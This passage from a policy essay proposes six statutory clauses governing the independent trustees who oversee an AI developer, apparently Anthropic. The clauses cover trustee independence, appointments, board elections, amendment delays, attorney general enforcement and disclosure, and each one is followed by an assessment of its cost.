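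1. *Trustees, their spouses or partners and their minor children may not own shares or options in the developer. They may not accept any payment from it except a trustee's fixed fee. Shares held through a fund do not count if they make up less than 5% of the fund.*

This would be a small burden for Anthropic, since the trustees already accept most of it. Some candidates would have to ask a spouse to sell shares and perhaps pay tax on the gain. A spouse who worked for Anthropic would have to leave the company, or the candidate would have to decline the seat. Bernanke could continue to help with Anthropic's research, but only without extra pay.

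2. *Only the trustees may appoint, renew or remove a trustee, except as clause 5 provides. The developer may give them its views in writing. If a seat has been empty for six months, a court may fill it from a list that the trustees supply.*

The company would lose the chance to raise doubts privately, and some useful warnings about a candidate are hard to put in writing. The trustees might also choose hastily to meet the deadline. Because the list would come from the trustees, a judge could not appoint anyone they had not proposed.

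3. *The trustees may elect and remove a majority of the directors without anyone else's consent.*

This is the most expensive clause. It would restore the trustees' full control of the seventh seat, which might lead investors to pay less for the shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each 1% drop in the share price would take $15 billion off the company's value. Legislators should drop this clause first if they have to drop one to pass the rest.

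4. *A change that reduces the trustees' powers, whether by amendment, merger or any other means, takes effect 60 days after the developer publishes it and notifies the attorney general. If the trustees oppose the change, votes held by founders and executives do not count towards it.*

The 60-day delay could hold up a merger or an urgent fix to a bad rule. The founders would resist losing a power they may have. The delay is also longer than the 21 days California accepted from OpenAI, but the extra time seems reasonable because the attorney general would start with less knowledge of Anthropic.

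5. *The attorney general may ask the Court of Chancery to enforce these duties and to remove a trustee who has seriously breached them. The attorney general may not appoint or remove a trustee directly.*

Delaware would need lawyers who understood AI companies, and developers could reimburse the state for that expense, as OpenAI's nonprofit must reimburse California. The political risk is harder to limit because Delaware elects its attorney general, and a candidate might promise to sue an unpopular company or accept donations from a friendly one. A judge would have to agree before a trustee lost a seat, which prevents the worst abuses but not the expense and worry of a baseless lawsuit.

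6. *The developer must publish the trust agreement and any contract that limits how the trustees use their votes. Each year the trustees must publish their outside interests, any payment above $50,000 from the developer, its founders or its charitable fund to a trustee's employer, and the number of requests for information that the developer refused.*

The paperwork would be cheap for a body that received $8.4 million in nine months. Some donors and charities would dislike the publicity. Anthropic might also discourage the trustees from asking for sensitive information in writing, so that it had fewer refusals to report. But the payments are worth disclosing, especially because Shah helps manage the Public Benefit Fund, which could grow along with the company he oversees. Infobae reports that Anthropic's board can add up to 2% more to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the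 previous milestone.

Anthropic could adopt nearly all of this without a statute. It could publish the agreement and the yearly report now, and the trustees and stockholders could probably write the limits on amendment into the charter. Only the clause on the attorney general clearly needs a statute, because a company cannot give a public official new powers through a contract with its trustees.
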